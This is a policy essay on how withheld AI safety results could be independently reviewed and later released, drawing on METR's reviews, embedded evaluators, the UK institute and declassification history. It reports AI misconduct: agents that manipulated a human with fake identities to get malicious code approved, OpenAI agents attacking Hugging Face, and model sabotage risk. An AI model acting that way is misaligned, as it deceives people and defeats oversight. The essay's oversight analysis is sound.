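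The same approach could help people who want a model's verdict. An agency that said only that the verdict would "reveal methods" might have to explain how a single word could reveal them. In the Protect Democracy lawsuit, the approach could make the government explain more clearly why a finished framework counts as internal deliberation. But an agency that described a plausible danger would probably win, even if an expert would find the danger small.

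The case also shows that several reviewers can examine the same secret without releasing it. The senators' 2021 letter asked for a faster declassification review of the privacy board's report on the CIA programme. The board had investigated, the senators had read its report and objected to the secrecy, and a judge had considered the redactions in their letter, all of which stayed in place. The secrecy may have been justified, but only the judge had the power to end it, and the judge relied on the agencies' descriptions.

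Courts are slow too. The privacy group sued in 2022 and was still waiting for explanations three years later.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Most of this system does not cover a developer's own results. Except in the Illinois audits that begin in 2028, outsiders generally see withheld material only if the developer lets them.

The best-documented example is the work of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In October 2025, it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of "sabotage", in which a model secretly acts against its developer or users and contributes to a catastrophe (METR, 2025). METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts. It also received Anthropic's unredacted internal review and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

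METR did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It compared the unredacted report with the public version and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had cut and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons (METR, 2026). People who support withholding with an outside check want something close to this. Readers who can't see a missing passage can at least learn whether someone else thinks the reason for removing it is honest.

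These reviews also led to changes. METR looked at two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR reports that it saw five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report, on the risk that models could automate AI research, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described, and promised a further review if the changes affected its opinions (METR, 2026).

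METR meets several of the five conditions. It has the full text and the technical skill. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access to models and free computing. But in these reviews it had no power to publish a redacted passage, and Anthropic could have stopped inviting it. The reviews covered sabotage and automated research, so readers can learn little from them about whether Anthropic was right to withhold a score from a biology or hacking test.

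METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its early 2026 pilot with four companies as an improvement on earlier deals that required companies' approval for some reports. But METR acknowledges that any of the four could leave silently before approving the use of its private information. A company with alarming results could therefore have left without readers knowing that it had taken part. Companies could also redact their private information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

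Whether Anthropic's risk reports get an outside review depends partly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic's rules let the trust request a review, but Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the report the company published in August 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing that report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons anyway.

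The August report also included a review written by Claude. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, staff messages and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model can read far more of this than a human team could, so the review may well find mistakes. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose what it could see and can switch it off, so it can't replace an outside reviewer.

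### Who could edit the Hugging Face report

Three researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI first gave them two days at its offices. This grew to six days over three visits, but they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

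OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the researchers' report. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

They also admitted that, when deciding what to write, edit and redact, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That worry was sensible, since a report harsh enough to end such invitations could leave the public knowing less. Any reviewer who depends on an invitation has to weigh candor against future access, but a reviewer with a legal right to investigate wouldn't have to.

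The researchers also had too little time to read all the material themselves, which limited the value of their access. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and warned that these had much worse judgement than people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) used this to argue that the study was incomplete. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers' own warning supports the argument.

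### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." More than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

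As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic offered METR much better terms ten days later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company wanted evaluators to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions because it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety itself. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally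 privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material.

OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November. One of them, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the company's models during training, and mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The publication terms are clearer for some evaluators than for others:

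| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings without a veto, subject to redactions it can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential material |
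| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether the company's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Its assessment, under conditions it has agreed with OpenAI |

Of these reviewers, SecureBio comes closest to checking withheld dangerous-capability results, but it has the weakest right to publish. If it thought Anthropic had withheld a biological-uplift score without good reason, it would need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review. OpenAI's assessors mostly study whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, so nobody has promised they will check what OpenAI leaves out of its hacking or biology results.

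Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a deal in which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction limits what readers can conclude. The paper calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the deal.

The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer says the company repeated a failed test with easier questions and reported only the second result. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't establish it another way, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited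 its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it also gives the company a lot of control over the kind of information that would reveal selective reporting.

OpenAI also decides in advance which staff Apollo's team can speak to freely. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained to Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, which is far less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

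Financial ties can also weaken reviewers' independence, and Anthropic is less consistent about these. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But it will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

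All these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies that signed the White House accord can choose their own auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost."

### Britain's institute and its early access

Britain's AI Security Institute answers to the British government, so it doesn't risk dismissal by the American president or the loss of a contract with an AI company. It also has skilled staff and far more money than CAISI. It doesn't review the US government's redactions, but it can make them less important by testing the same models and publishing its own results.

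In August 2026, the institute reported that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done harmful things during routine cyber tests that nobody asked them to do. In the worst case, an agent created fake online identities to persuade a human to approve malicious code, The Indian Express reported. The institute published this even though the versions it had tested weren't available to the public. CAISI had published no assessment devoted to an American model since 2024.

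Anthropic then launched an important model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without letting the British institute test it first, although American testers had seen it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro did not get an explanation from the company. Anthropic may have feared more trouble with the US government, whose export controls had restricted two of its models in June, but nobody has confirmed this.

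The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, about the decision. He said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so the British had not been singled out. He did not explain why Anthropic had excluded everyone abroad. He also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and was in daily contact with Anthropic and other companies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

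Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the office made the request because the companies were American, and claimed that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also covered the request.

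A government has a reasonable case for looking first at a model built in its own country, especially if the model can break into that government's networks. A delay of a few days would do little harm. But if the American review lasted until the model went on sale, the British could no longer warn anyone before release, and the United States would have kept their findings from the public without classifying any documents.

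On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reported. He didn't list all the models, so it is unclear whether the institute ever got Mythos 5.1.

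Narayan admitted that the access might not last. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." Britain's agreements with the developers are voluntary, so a company can stop cooperating by its own choice or because Washington asks it to.

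The institute isn't fully independent of its own government either, because it is part of a ministry. On 30 November it published a letter, dated the day before, warning Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it published the letter because Burnham had asked it to. The quick publication was good for openness, but a prime minister who disliked the warning might not have asked, and nothing suggests that the institute could have overruled him.

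Burnham also offered the institute's testing expertise to other countries. If several governments tested the same models, one of them could publish what the others withheld, and Washington would have to persuade developers to shut out all of them. The governments would still depend on the developers for early access.

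## How long results should stay secret

A reviewer who rightly upholds a redaction in March can't know whether it will still make sense in December. By then the software's maker may have fixed the flaw, or another developer may have given away a model that hacks just as well. When American officials classify something, they already have to decide when the secrecy will end. They often miss these deadlines, which are also much too far off for an AI model.

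### The deadlines in Executive Order 13526

Under the White House's 2009 order, an official who classifies information must set a date or event for its declassification, based on how long it will stay sensitive. If the official can't settle on an earlier date or event, they mark it for declassification in ten years, or in up to 25 years if they think it is sensitive enough. The official can set a longer period only for information that would identify a human source or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

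Under a second deadline, records of historical value lose their classified status at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt specific information in nine categories, such as details that would help with weapons of mass destruction or reveal current weaknesses in infrastructure. Most exempt information loses its classified status after 50 years. The White House's *21st Century Government* presented the order as the first to establish that no record may stay classified indefinitely.

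People in the United States can ask for a declassification review before these dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* notes. But an agency that has reviewed the same information in the past two years doesn't have to review it again.

If an NSA official classified a verdict on an AI model in August 2026 and used the ten-year default, the public would see it in August 2036, when hardly anyone is likely to be using the model. But the order also lets the official tie the release to an event. Under existing law, he could set the verdict to be released when a model that anyone can download reaches the same score.

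None of this applies to CAISI's unclassified assessments or a company's own results, which their holders can keep secret for as long as they like.

### Why backlogs defeat the deadlines

Release at 25 years is officially automatic, but agencies want to read the records first so they can claim exemptions. A memo that quotes three agencies has to go to all three. Someone must also check it for nuclear secrets, which the order doesn't cover. Archivists must then process it before a historian can read it.

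A small staff shortage can turn this into a long delay. Suppose 100,000 pages reach their deadline each year and reviewers can handle 80,000. After ten years, 200,000 pages are waiting, which would take the reviewers two and a half years to clear. By 2009 the backlog at the National Archives was more than 400 million pages, and President Obama gave the new National Declassification Center four years to deal with it.

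In *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, David (2007) found "mixed success" in the declassification programme that President Clinton started in 1995. Agencies were finally reviewing records that had sat in vaults for years, and they declassified a fairly large share. But they exempted many high-level documents, and researchers had trouble getting the records that were declassified.

Even with far fewer results to release, AI testers could build up a backlog if every release needed several signatures. The simplest way to prevent this is to publish each finding on its due date unless someone has renewed its secrecy in writing. Someone should review transcripts before they are released, because a clerk's mistake could otherwise make a working attack public.

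### Nuclear secrets, released and then checked again

In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began an openness programme by disclosing 204 previously unannounced US nuclear tests. She also released figures on plutonium production and promised to open records on radiation experiments on people. Her department then reviewed which nuclear secrets still needed protection. Because the classification of nuclear secrets does not expire automatically, officials had never been required to reconsider them, even though some had lost most of their military value decades earlier.

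Agencies were declassifying old files quickly under Clinton's order, and reviewers missed nuclear-weapons information in some of them. In October 1998, Congress required a plan to prevent such mistakes, which meant checking records page by page unless they were highly unlikely to contain such information. A year later, it extended the checks to records that were already open.

By 2006, the Energy Department had spent $22 million to survey more than 200 million pages of released records and withdraw about 6,640 of them, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. Most of the withdrawn pages, which made up about one in 30,000 of those surveyed, covered subjects such as the numbers and locations of old weapons rather than how to build them.

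The check may still have been worth the money, since one page of good design information could be very dangerous. But it slowed the release of a huge number of harmless pages and couldn't take back copies people had already made. AI testers could avoid much of this by separating the dangerous details from the finding when they write the report, rather than having someone search for them years later.

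### The board that could order a release

In 1992, Congress passed a law that presumed every record about President Kennedy's assassination should be public immediately. An agency that wanted to postpone a release had to produce clear and convincing evidence of harm, and a board of five private citizens decided whether it had done so. Only the president could overrule the board on executive branch records.

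From 1994 to 1998, the Assassination Records Review Board voted on more than 27,000 redacted records and got agencies to agree to release about 33,000 more. When it let an agency withhold something, it set a date or event for release. It could also replace the secret text with a substitute phrase, so a reader might learn, for example, that a blacked-out name belonged to a CIA officer.

The board probably succeeded because it dealt with a defined set of records and agencies had to win each argument for secrecy in front of people who didn't work for them. Its main weakness appeared after it closed. The law required everything still secret to come out by October 2017 unless the president certified that the harm outweighed the public interest. President Trump postponed part of the release, President Biden postponed it again, and a large batch of records came out only in March 2025. A deadline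 that the president can extend does little to force out records that worry his own agencies, although he at least has to extend it in public.

### Court opinions with a summary as the fallback

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves government surveillance in secret. Until 2015, it could interpret a law in a surprising way without the public ever finding out. That year, the USA Freedom Act required the director of national intelligence to review each opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as practicable. A director who can't publish even a redacted version must normally release an unclassified summary of the interpretation.

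The rule has led to embarrassing disclosures. In October 2018, the court ruled that the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted communications violated the law and the Fourth Amendment. The government published the opinion in October 2019, after losing an appeal. A one-year delay is short for classified records but would be long for a test of an AI model. In 2024, Congress limited these reviews to 180 days.

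The fallback is the most useful part for AI, because an agency that couldn't publish a test report would still have to tell the public in a few sentences what it had concluded. However, the executive branch does the review, writes the summary, and can argue about which opinions are significant. An AI rule could avoid that argument by covering every verdict.

### Software flaws the government keeps for itself

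The closest existing model for AI results is the process the US government uses when it finds a flaw in software. It can tell the maker, so that the flaw can be fixed, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. The White House published the rules in 2017. Officials from several agencies, including some with no interest in hacking, weigh the two options. The default is to disclose the flaw unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in keeping it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. If they keep the flaw secret, they must reconsider every year until it is disclosed or becomes publicly known.

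The annual reconsideration seems to have some effect. An unclassified report that Senator Ron Wyden released in 2025 said the government had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, ten of which had gone through the process in an earlier year. The report didn't say how many flaws the government had kept, so outsiders can't tell whether ten is a lot.

Events in 2017 showed the danger of keeping a software flaw secret for years. According to former officials, the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Microsoft issued a fix in March, and in April an anonymous group published the agency's stolen hacking tool. In May, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. Many of the victims hadn't installed the fix, and an earlier warning would have given them more time to do so.

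The default is worth copying for AI results, but yearly review is too slow, because a similar model has recently become available to everyone in less than a year.

### A deadline for a withheld score

Suppose a developer gives a new model to a few trusted partners, and the government withholds the model's hacking score because publishing it would reveal what the model can do. Keeping the score secret is much less useful once attackers can download an equally good model and test it themselves. So the deadline for publishing the score depends on how far "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, are behind the best closed ones.

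In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in general ability. For each day from January to late May, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's.

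In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British institute AISI tested two Chinese models on hacking alone. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

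If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match the model in the example between 1 September and 1 December. The ten-year default would keep the score secret for about 17 to 30 times as long as that lag. Even in 1970, the Seitz task force thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years.

If a result stayed secret until an open-weight model caught up, the warning would come too late. Hospitals that first hear about the danger when criminals can already download a similar model have had no time to prepare. AISI describes the time before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders, but only defenders who know about the new capability can use it.

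Defenders need the warning early enough to prepare before an open-weight model catches up. Suppose hospitals need three months to strengthen their networks. If an open-weight model catches up four months after 1 May, the warning has to come by 1 June; if it takes seven months, the deadline is 1 September. Since nobody knows the gap in advance, a cautious official would publish the verdict within a month, but could withhold detailed scores for each type of attack until an open-weight model catches up.

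The gap could be longer for an unusually good model. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and partly because developers don't always release their best closed models. The second reason matters here because a government might withhold the scores of unreleased models in particular. AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was a big jump.

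Experts disagree about whether freely available models have already caught up with the strongest closed ones at hacking. Uren argued in June 2026 that they had (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, and The Decoder reported that the later Kimi K3 was still far behind the leaders on offensive tasks.

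Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading American models at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. Whether an open-weight model has caught up can therefore depend on the test, so officials would have to name the test when they withhold the score. Someone other than the developer would have to run it, because the reported scores may overstate GLM-5.3's ability if its developer chose the tests. Officials should also set a final date for releasing the score, perhaps seven months after the first partners get the model, and let an outside reviewer extend it by three months at a time.

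### Why a biological protocol needs a different rule

This reasoning doesn't apply to a transcript that contains a working protocol for making a pathogen more dangerous. A hacking score goes out of date when better models appear, but someone can still follow the protocol ten years later without an AI model.

Keeping a protocol secret can still be useful after an open-weight model can write the same one. A model might produce twenty protocols of which one works, and an amateur couldn't tell which. He could find out from a government report if officials had checked the protocols. The figures above don't show whether secrecy is still useful in such cases, since AISI says its cyber results can't support conclusions about other abilities.

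Such a protocol should have no automatic release date, only a regular review of whether vaccines, treatments or controls on laboratory supplies have made it safe to publish. The 2009 order already makes a similar exception for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The exception for AI tests should cover only the protocol. An official could still publish the verdict that the model gave dangerous help, and shouldn't be able to keep a score secret for 50 years just because it came from the same test as the protocol.

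### Releasing a result when something happens

A date is easy to check but is only a guess about when the danger will end. An event can fit the danger better. Four events suit different parts of an AI test:

| Event | What the holder could then release | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software's maker issues a fix | Details of the flaw and the transcript that revealed it | Many users haven't installed the fix |
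| An open-weight model matches the capability | Detailed scores and comparisons | People disagree about which test counts |
| The developer puts safeguards in place | The trick that got past the old safeguards | The trick still works on an older version |
| The developer retires the model | Remaining prompts and test conditions | The same prompts work on its successor |

If results are kept secret until safeguards are in place, that condition will never be met for an open-weight model, because people can keep running the original copy and remove any protection. For a closed model, the testers should repeat their old attack to see whether it still works before they publish it. If the model has been retired, they should also try the attack on its successor.

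A rule that ties release to an event, such as a fix, should also set a latest release date, because some events take a very long time to happen. Anthropic (2026) had told software maintainers about 5,087 flaws by 2 November and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. The share fixed should rise, since some of the reports were recent. But under a rule that released details only after a fix, nearly 4,500 flaws would have had no release date.

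The details of a bug can remain dangerous for a while after it is fixed. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

AI makes that delay less useful, because a model can often work out the flaw by studying the fix. Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of the 18 recent Firefox security fixes Anthropic gave it. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox fixes that users hadn't received yet, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that ability doesn't need the bug report, but the delay still stops less capable attackers, so a few weeks seems more reasonable than immediate release or half a year.

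### Committing to a result before publishing it

Any delay gives the holder time to change the story. A tester who privately recorded a 14% success rate in May could publish a file in December that gives 4%. Cryptographic commitment prevents this, and it is cheap. It uses the same kind of fingerprint that a tester could publish for a test plan, but with a few extra precautions:

1. The tester writes the result in a file, together with the model's version, the test conditions and the date.
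2. She adds a long random number to the file.
3. She runs the file through a public formula called a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, the hash.
4. She publishes the hash immediately, in a place where outsiders can keep dated copies, and keeps the file secret.
5. When the secrecy ends, she publishes the file, including the random number.
6. Anyone can run the file through the same formula. If the result matches the hash from May, she hasn't altered the file.

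This works because nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from a good hash, or to find two different files with the same hash. Changing 14% to 4% in the file would produce a completely different hash.

The file needs a random number because test results are short enough to guess. If the file contained only the number of successes in 100 attempts, there would be 101 possible files. An attacker could compute the hash of each in less than a second and see which one matched. With a long enough random number in the file, there would be too many possible files to try.

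The tester should also publish a separate hash for each part of the result. If one hash covered the score and the transcripts together, she couldn't later prove the score without releasing the transcripts too.

Anthropic set a deadline for publishing details of some flaws that Mythos Preview found. When the company announced the model on 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unfixed, so they couldn't describe those flaws. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes of documents on several flaws and attacks, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

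Anthropic has since expanded this into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. At first, an entry gives only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, it adds the flaw's severity, and when the disclosure period ends, it names the software and the type of flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how to download a revealed file and check it against its hash.

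The ledger has weaknesses. The security company VulnCheck complained that Anthropic hadn't updated it in its first three weeks and had reserved the right to change the deadlines. VulnCheck also found several flaws that seemed to have been fixed before Anthropic reported them, which could mean somebody else had found them first. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, and the company notes that a date can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. An outsider can therefore be sure only of the day somebody saved a copy of the ledger.

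A matching hash also doesn't show whether the file is true or complete. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". A tester could write a false score in May, publish its hash, and reveal the same false score in December. She could run ten tests and publish hashes for only the three that went well. She could also publish hashes of two files, one in which the model crossed the danger threshold and one in which it didn't, and later reveal whichever suited her.

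Anthropic's ledger makes the last trick easier to spot because a withdrawn entry stays on the list with its hash and date. If test results had a similar ledger, readers could ask about every entry that the tester never opened. To prevent her from refusing to open an entry, the rules could make her leave the file and the random number with an outsider, who would publish them on the due date. Neither measure would reveal a test that she never entered. Somebody would still have to compare the ledger with the computer logs to find it.
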